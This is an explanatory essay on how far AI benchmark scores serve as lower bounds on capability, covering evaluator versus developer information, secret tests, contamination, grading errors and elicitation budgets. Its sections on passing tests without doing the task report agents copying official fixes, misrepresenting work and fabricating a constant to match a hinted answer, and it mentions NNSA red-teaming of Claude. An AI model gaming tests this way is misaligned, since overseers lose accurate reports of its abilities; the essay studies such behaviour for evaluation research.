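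The main factor is closely tied to simpler facts about the models, so calling it "general capability" may be misleading. Zhu found that release date explains about half the variation in this factor. Kearns found that model size explains 47% of the variation in a factor that accounted for 72% of what the tests had in common, and argues that this factor is a stand-in for size.

Kearns's evidence is that the factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, when the analysis included size and rescaled the scores. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have caused the split.

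Results also vary with the scaffold. When *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* added results from other scaffolds, for a total of 16 combinations of model and scaffold, the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 73.7% to 67.1%. The second component's share rose to 10.1%, and the paper interprets this component as the effect of the scaffold. An evaluator who tests every model with the same scaffold would miss this source of variation.

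All these figures concern differences between models' overall scores. Predicting whether a given model will pass a given item is a separate problem, closer to the example of the developer who knows which items were in the training data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe, which rates 16,108 test items on how much of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge they require. Running a model on the items gives a capability profile, which shows how the model's success rate falls as each demand rises. A simple predictor can use a new item's ratings to estimate the model's chance of passing it.

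The ADeLe Team gives results for 15 models, all released by early 2025. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates an item the model passed above one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new items from tasks used to fit the predictor, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks that were new to it. Every model's score was lower on the new tasks. The predictors used only item ratings and past results, so these scores do not indicate how much training records and private tests could improve a developer's predictions.

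## When the evaluator has something the developer lacks

The bounds on attainable results and on explained variation both assume nested information, meaning that the developer has everything the evaluator used. But an outside evaluator may have test questions the developer has never seen, knowledge the developer is not allowed to have, a better tool, or a better way of checking answers. The evaluator may then get a result that the developer could not obtain or predict alone.

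### What an evaluator can bring

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has most of the solutions, but that Epoch set aside 50 for which OpenAI would get only the questions. On the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch withheld the questions and solutions for 20 of the 48 problems it used for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 withheld problems. The model therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had. There are too few problems for a close comparison, but the results show no sign that access to the problems helped.

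The law sometimes prevents an evaluator from sharing what it knows. For a year, staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tried to get dangerous answers from Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes that the NNSA had to keep some information classified and that Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Each side therefore had information the other lacked. The same may be true under agreements the US government announced with several developers in May 2026. The standards agency NIST (2026) says the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

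An evaluator may also be better than the developer at checking answers. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, ten questions from their own mathematical research, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI tried all ten with an unreleased model and, Scientific American reported, thought six of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2 after the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis showed that the proof was wrong.

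The project's second round, in June 2026, is an example of a better tool. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten unpublished problems, and expert referees marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI entered its public model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with its own prompt. A team based mainly at ETH Zürich entered ProofCouncil, a scaffold that relies mostly on the same model but also calls models from Google and Anthropic. On problem 3, in probability, ProofCouncil's answer passed with minor revisions and seems to contain a new result, while OpenAI's entry failed.

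ProofCouncil spent $712 on that problem and OpenAI's entry spent $16. Spending does not fully explain the difference in results, because a scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, spent $637 on the problem with the same main model and also failed. OpenAI might have done better with unreleased models, which the rules excluded.

Sometimes a user brings little more than the task. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. One of these people, an engineer named Carter Church, gave GPT-6 Astra a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Church used one prompt and one low-resolution scan. Astra found a partial key online that nobody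 had connected with this letter. The key gave the meaning of 33 of the letter's 155 signs, and Astra worked out the rest. The whole job took six hours.

Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. To verify the solution, Church consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. The solution could also be checked against a letter from Napoleon telling the sender what the message should contain. The coded letter was in a public archive, so OpenAI could have tried it too. Church's contribution was choosing this letter from the countless tasks someone could give the model. No developer can try them all, so users are likely to keep finding abilities that in-house tests missed.

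### A counterexample

Suppose a system's result on a task is Y = A + B + noise. A is something only the evaluator knows, such as how hard a secret question is. B is something only the developer knows, such as how well the training data covered the topic. A, B and the noise are independent, with variances of 4, 1 and 1, so the variance of Y is 6.

| Who | Knows | Variance explained | Variance left | Explained share |
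|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Developer | B | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Both together | A and B | 5 | 1 | 83% |

The evaluator's 67% is a lower bound on the 83% that the evaluator and developer explain together, because their pooled information includes A. It is not a lower bound on the developer's 17%. The shares add up exactly only because A and B are independent.

The developer's information is still more useful for some purposes. Someone might want to predict B itself, perhaps to decide which topics need more training data. The developer's information predicts B perfectly, while the evaluator's doesn't help at all. Neither party could produce the other's information by adding noise to its own, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank the two sets of information.

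A developer will usually know many more variables than an evaluator does. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) examines whether a similar advantage leads to greater accuracy in medical diagnosis and hiring. It compares an algorithm that sees the same large set of facts about every person with a human expert who sees fewer facts, chosen to suit each person. If nobody knows in advance which facts matter, the algorithm is more accurate on average once there are enough facts. When the algorithm sees 90% of the facts and the expert sees 10%, a total of 14 facts is enough.

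This result favours the developer, but its main assumption often fails in AI testing, where everyone knows in advance that the answer key to a secret test matters a great deal. Iakovlev and Liang find that their result can fail when a few facts matter much more than the rest and the expert can learn all of the important ones, as the evaluator does with A in the example.

### What the evaluator's result still establishes

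The best attainable result behaves the same way. Suppose an evaluator gets 52% with a scaffold that nobody else has, while the developer has only prompts and reaches 40%. The proof that the developer can do at least as well as the evaluator fails at its second step, because the developer doesn't have the evaluator's best method.

If the score is sound, this system did reach 52% with that scaffold and budget, so 52% is still a lower bound on the best score that someone with both the evaluator's methods (E) and the developer's methods (D) could obtain. That best score, V(E ∪ D), is at least as high as both V(E) and V(D). It may be higher than either if someone can combine methods from the two sets, for instance by using the evaluator's scaffold with the developer's fine-tuned model.

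This pooled result is often the one that matters when deciding whether to release a model, because once the model is public, people with tools and knowledge that the developer lacks can use it. If an evaluator gets a dangerous result from a sound test, the developer should therefore take it seriously even if they cannot reproduce it, since they may only be missing the right scaffold.

### Handing over the record and the means

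The developer's information again includes all of the evaluator's if the evaluator hands over the questions, settings, outputs and marks, along with whatever the developer needs to repeat the work. In the numerical example, the developer then knows both A and B and explains 83%, so the evaluator's 67% is again a lower bound on the developer's share.

A bare score helps the developer much less. If the evaluator reveals only the average of Y over all tasks, the developer is no better at telling one task from another and still explains 17% of the variance in Y. Suppose the evaluator also reveals whether A is above or below its average on each task. If A follows a bell curve, this explains about 64% of A's variance, or 2.55 out of 4. Adding the 1 from B gives 3.55 out of 6, or 59%, which is still less than the evaluator explains.

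Knowing a score is also not enough to reproduce it. A developer that learns someone else reached 52% can raise its estimate of what is possible, but its own best result stays at 40% until it gets the scaffold they used.

On June 10, 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues, who organised First Proof, published nearly everything they had: the problems, the human and AI proofs, the referees' reports, the costs, the logs and the scaffolds' code. OpenAI could then run ProofCouncil itself, if it paid for the Google and Anthropic models that ProofCouncil calls. But the reports cover only the 39 proofs that the four systems produced, and the organisers could not pass on the referees' skill, so marking a new proof would again take experts.

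The NNSA had to be more selective, and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. To test the classifier without real conversations, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the results matched the right labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic can now recognise many dangerous conversations, but it cannot tell from this whether Claude's answers in them are correct.

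### Secret tests change what developers train for

So far the system has been the same whether or not the evaluator kept anything secret. But developers train their models partly to do well on tests, so secrecy can affect the system too. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, treat this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each side knows of some of the tasks that matter to society, and their lists may overlap only partly. The game has three steps:

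1. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test tasks and score them.
2. The developer trains whichever model it expects to score highest.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a secret list, the developer does best to train for every task it thinks might come up, putting more effort into the more likely ones.

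Suppose four skills are equally important and the evaluator can test only two. Suppose also that devoting a share x of the training effort to a skill gives a score of √x, so half the effort gives 71% and a quarter gives 50%.

| | Tested skills | Untested skills | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows which two skills are on the test | 71% | 0% | 35% |
| The developer thinks all four are equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |

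Secrecy lowers the measured score from 71% to 50% but raises the average over all four skills from 35% to 50%. The 71% is valid for the two tested skills, but it is not a lower bound on the four-skill average.

Secrecy helps here only if the developer overestimates the evaluator. A developer who worked out which two skills the evaluator could test would go back to training only for those. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4B × TV. B is the largest difference the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the loss can never exceed B, the guarantee is useful only when TV is below a quarter.

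Repeated testing makes things worse, because the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. Suppose the developer's beliefs are right at first, there are N possible tasks, and the evaluator reveals k of them per round. After t rounds, society's loss is at most 4B × kt / (kt + N). With 400 possible tasks, this limit stops being useful after 33 rounds at four tasks per round, and after four rounds at 32 tasks per round. Using fewer tasks slows the developer's learning but makes the scores noisier, since halving the number of tasks roughly doubles the variance.

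Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep correcting the test's gaps, for example by adding tasks based on failures that users report. They simulated 200 rounds of the game with tasks modelled on a public benchmark. Society's loss kept growing without corrections, but with them it rose at first and then fell. The simulated developers responded as the theory assumes, so the simulation is weak evidence about real companies.

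*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. It measures how far each benchmark's scores exceeded the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best. Making the tests private narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded. The paper presents these findings as hypotheses to test.

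### Secrecy makes results harder to check

If the evaluator keeps a test secret, the developer cannot check the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems, or 42%. Few outsiders could have found these errors, since Epoch had published only twelve problems. But secrecy cannot fully explain why the errors were not found earlier, because OpenAI had access to most of the solutions and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one of the public problems also had a mistake.

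Keeping the questions secret can also weaken the test. An evaluator who runs a model through the developer's own service sends the developer the questions. To avoid this, Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers. The servers failed so often that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems, which made the result less precise. The First Proof organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, tried out candidate problems only on services that promised to keep no data. They could not get ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on those terms, so they could not check beforehand whether that model, one of those they would later test, could already solve the problems.

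One compromise is to keep the test secret until it is over and then publish everything, as First Proof did. The developer can then check the result, but the evaluator needs new problems for the next test.

An evaluator can also choose tasks that need no secret answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI links to the proofs that are public, so a developer can check those without relying on the evaluator's judgement. Mathematicians and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, and future models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI says it can deal with this by leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data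 ends.

People can also check a solution to a cipher without already knowing the answer, because a wrong key is very unlikely to turn 1,300 signs into a coherent letter. But only someone with the classified facts can tell whether an answer to the NNSA's questions about weapons is right.

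## When the score itself is too high

A developer who has everything the evaluator used can repeat the run and get the same score. But if the original score was too high, for instance because the answers had leaked, the repeated score will be too high as well.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. In the earlier example, a system passed 60% of a test but only 30% of the unfamiliar items, and the developer could see which items were familiar. An evaluator without access to the training data has to look for signs of familiarity in the model's output.

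*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports very plain signs of benchmark leakage in a study of four Chinese base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, though none of these were in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a typo, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a test of general knowledge.

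The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, giving no credit for any item the model had reproduced.

| Model | Original average | No credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

An adjusted score can be too low, because the model might have solved some leaked items unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4% after adjustment, and ERNIE can presumably program better than that. An adjusted score can also be too high, because the check catches only items that a model reproduces almost word for word, including the answer.

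ERNIE dropped from first place to last, which may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares results on original and paraphrased items for 47 public models, most of them older, and finds that contamination raises scores but seldom changes the ranking. That helps someone choosing between models, but if every score is five points too high, any lower bound based on those scores is too high by the same amount.

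Even unpublished questions can reach a developer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Some of the experts who supplied them had used AI tools to help solve them, so the team cannot rule out a leak, though the companies behind those tools may be able to check.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on problems that people reported in open-source Python software. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds if they all pass. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped make popular. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two problems as the reasons, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

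One reason was that the tests rejected correct work. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the remaining failures. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Others checked for features the description left out. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%.

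The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given little more than the task's ID.

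OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI could in principle search its own training data, but the evidence it published about its own model is indirect, and an outsider could collect the same kind.

### Grading errors in both directions

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the faults again make tasks unfairly hard, but some tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

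The best models had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or leaked solutions could explain others.

In TheoPhysEval, errors in the reference solutions at first made the score too low. The answers are numbers or sequences that are hard to guess, and GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 problems right. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched the solutions the experts then corrected.

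A mistake in this kind of answer key nearly always lowers the score, because a system's wrong answer is unlikely to match the wrong number in the key unless the system made the same mistake as the expert. A weak software test raises the score, because many incomplete programs can pass it. Evaluators who recheck only the failures will find the errors that lowered a score and miss the ones that raised it. The developer may be able to find both kinds sooner, since it has more attempts to examine.

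### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can also pass by a route the test's designers did not intend. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether each of 3,810 passing runs from five sets of agent tests was earned. The team counted an unearned pass as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented its work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a common method was to copy the official fix from the project's stored history.

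Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that each model passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may be less inclined to cheat, but some of them may have had less opportunity, because agents did not have the same access to the internet and to project history in every run.

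Removing credit for a violation does not show what the model could have done honestly. In one task, three models had copied a description of a robot from the internet instead of working it out from the files provided. Luo and colleagues blocked internet access and gave each model three more attempts. Fable 5 succeeded on one attempt, and the other two models failed all three.

The evaluator METR (2026) had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated.

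| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

Anyone who wants a lower bound would naturally count cheating as failure, since this credits the model only with work it did within the rules. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the basis of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and described incidents from its use inside the company. An evaluator who saw only final answers would have had much more trouble detecting the cheating.

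### Help from people, and changes of version

A person who gives hints or corrects mistakes can raise a score. Chandra and colleagues allowed no hints, and their weakest agent solved 21 of the 50 problems when it could use the web. They believe ordinary back-and-forth with a physicist would substantially improve even that agent's accuracy, though they did not test this. A score obtained with such help is a lower bound on what the person and the system can do together. That may be the right thing to measure if the worry is misuse by experts, but the score can be well above what the system would achieve alone.

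Even a small hint can make a score too high. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, a user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented a constant that gave its calculation a result beginning with those characters, and the result passed the test. When a developer publishes its own results, its staff know how often they stepped in, but readers don't unless the staff report it.

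A lower bound measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed ten fewer tasks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model cheated on only four of those ten, so cheating does not explain the whole difference. The rest may be due to chance or a change in the test conditions. The developer knows what changed between versions, but an outsider often has to rely on the developer to say which version is being tested. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called "railfree", so METR could at least test the version in question.

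### How much of a score could be luck

Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 independent items. Its true pass rate, the share it would pass over very many such items, might be lower than 60%, because it may have been lucky. The Wilson method gives a lower limit by finding the rate p for which the observed score is exactly 1.645 standard errors too high:

0.60 − p = 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/100).

The solution is about 0.52, meaning that if the true rate were 52%, a score of 60 or more would come up only about one time in twenty. The evaluator can therefore report 52% as a lower bound with 95% confidence, whereas the raw score exceeds the true rate about half the time.

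| Result | Score | One-sided 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 52% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 42% |
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 92% |

The calculation assumes the items are independent. If 100 items came in 20 groups of five, and the system always passed or failed a whole group together, there would be only 20 independent results and the limit would be 42%. Something similar happened in TheoPhysEval, where one agent made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

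The last row of the table shows Astra's score of 92% in TheoPhysEval. This is a floor for the kind of problems these experts would supply, under the same conditions. Running the same 50 problems again would show how consistent Astra is on them, but only new problems would reduce the uncertainty about its performance on similar ones. More data does not correct the earlier faults either, because a score from a thousand leaked items is precise but can still overstate what the system can do.

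### Choosing the best of many results

Luck matters more when someone tries several setups and reports the best. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 combinations of prompt and scaffold, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tests each on its own 100 items so that the errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of five points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will average

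50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%.

The usual confidence limit does not correct for this. If the best setup passes 59 items out of 100, the limit is 51%, which is above the true rate of 50%. The best setup will score at least 59 in about 60% of such searches. Retesting the chosen setup on items that were not used to choose it solves the problem. Its score will then average 50%, and the usual limit applies.

If the setups differ in their true success rates, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose those rates follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, the same size as the sampling error. On average, the top-scoring setup of the 20 will then score about 63% and have a true rate of about 57%. It was worth choosing, but its score still overstates what it can do.

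*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test items. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items when the set had 16 items, and one to five points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported improvement, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points.

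If someone uses fresh test items to choose again among prompts, settings or versions, the winner's score on those items can again be too high. The developer knows how many it tried, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't correct for the selection. The number of attempts matters less when someone can check a success on its own, as with a computer-verified proof, which is valid however many attempts failed before it.

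### From tested tasks to untested ones

People usually want to know how a system would do on tasks that were not on the test. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a limited number of tests can support a claim about those tasks. The easiest claim to support is about average performance on a known population of tasks. If the evaluator draws test items from that population at random, the result extends to the rest of it within sampling error, however the model works inside.

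A model may have to serve many populations, such as the customers of different businesses. If these have nothing in common, the number of items needed grows at least in proportion to the number of populations, m. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw one shared sample and reweight it to match each population. The number of items needed is then at most a constant times

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

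where ε is the error allowed, δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it, and V measures how far the populations differ from the shared pool. V is at most 1 if each population is an equally weighted half of the same stock of tasks. In that case, with a 5% risk, going from 10 populations to 1,000 less than doubles the number given by the formula. The evaluator does have to know what the populations are.

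A claim that a system follows a rule without exception is much harder to support. There are a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below a million. Suppose a system adds all of them correctly except for one block of 200,000 pairs at a random place in the list. An evaluator who tries a million pairs has at most about a 20% chance of finding a failure, yet the system gets more than 99.9999% of all pairs right. Random testing can therefore set a very high lower bound on the system's average accuracy, but it cannot show that the system never fails. Wu and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if the evaluator knows the system is fairly simple.

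The proofs apply to evaluators who can only ask questions. An evaluator who knows more about how the system works can sometimes rule out hidden failures. For example, a parity rule checks whether a chosen set of digits in a binary number contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the evaluator knows the system uses a parity rule, twenty random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in a million times. A developer who understood how its model adds might likewise be able to rule out a hidden block of failures.

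The wording of questions can make a score too high even when the tasks are well chosen. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson argue that a score is an inference about capability, and that most tests rely on the assumption that a model's errors are random and cancel out. But these errors often depend systematically on wording, settings and context. A test usually has one wording for each question, and the same few people may have written them all. If their style happens to suit a model, its score will be too high, and adding questions in the same style will not correct it. Jo and Wilson suggest testing several wordings of each question.

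The developer's preparation can also limit how far a result extends. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A puzzle could be new to the program, but the program's developer had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that type and had written the method into the code.

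Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a test of general ability should use tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. Such a skill is still real, and Chollet accepts that a task score is the right measure when doing that task is the whole aim. But the score is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody prepared for. An evaluator can write new questions, but only the developer knows which kinds of question its staff expected and trained the model to answer.

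Small changes to familiar tasks can reveal some of this preparation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, but both models' scores on the familiar tasks were well above what they could do on close variants.

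## How much ability ordinary testing leaves unmeasured

A sound score can still be far below what a system could do if its testers made more effort, even when the model is not deliberately underperforming. The elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and the best performance attainable with specified further effort. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Newer measurements of the gap range from almost nothing to 80 percentage points, depending on the task and on what the testers changed.

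### How testers get more out of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text before it. A good prompt improves performance by adding useful material to that text, such as a clear goal or a few worked examples. Wording still matters for the newest models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. A tester who leaves the goal vague may therefore get a poor score from a capable model.

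A scaffold lets a model work in a series of steps rather than give a single answer. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next command. If a step fails, the model can then try something else. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, a scaffold for long tasks also needs a way to save space. One method, called compaction, replaces the older part of the text with a summary.

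Tools let a model do things it does badly by writing alone, such as long exact calculations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played puzzle games when it could run code. In a maze game, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats such results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

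With more computation, a model can reason for longer or make more attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. The extra attempts are useful only if someone, or the model itself, can tell which answer is right.

Removing refusals matters most on dangerous tasks. A version of Astra without refusal training would have attempted all 60 of OpenAI's laboratory questions, so OpenAI could have graded every answer instead of assuming some were correct.

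Further training changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. An approach the model would have used once in a hundred attempts can become its usual one.

Outside evaluators can usually use all of these methods except further training and removing refusals, although a large budget may require more money and time than they have. They also depend on the developer's service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

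### What a larger budget adds

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much scores rise when models have more tokens to use. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit many answers in each run. It received feedback on whether each answer was right in only five of the ten runs.

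The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that published tests typically use. The last column rescales the gain to a tenfold increase in budget, assuming each doubling adds the same amount.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
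| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the team used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

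Submitting more than one answer also raised scores, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not.

The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Without feedback, neither the model nor its user would have known which submission to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The higher figures still matter to someone who can check answers easily, such as a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked.

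The team also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. A larger token budget would probably have raised the institute's results, so they are lower bounds even for the same models with the same simple scaffold.

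### The same model with and without its own reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a system must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses an adapter for the developer's service, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

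*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard setup. No model had scored 100% before. The gap was larger for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

Higher spending does not explain why the adapter worked. ARC Prize published the costs for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort, and the table shows three of them.

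| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The adapter runs were cheaper at all six levels, probably because the model could reuse earlier reasoning instead of working things out again from its notes.

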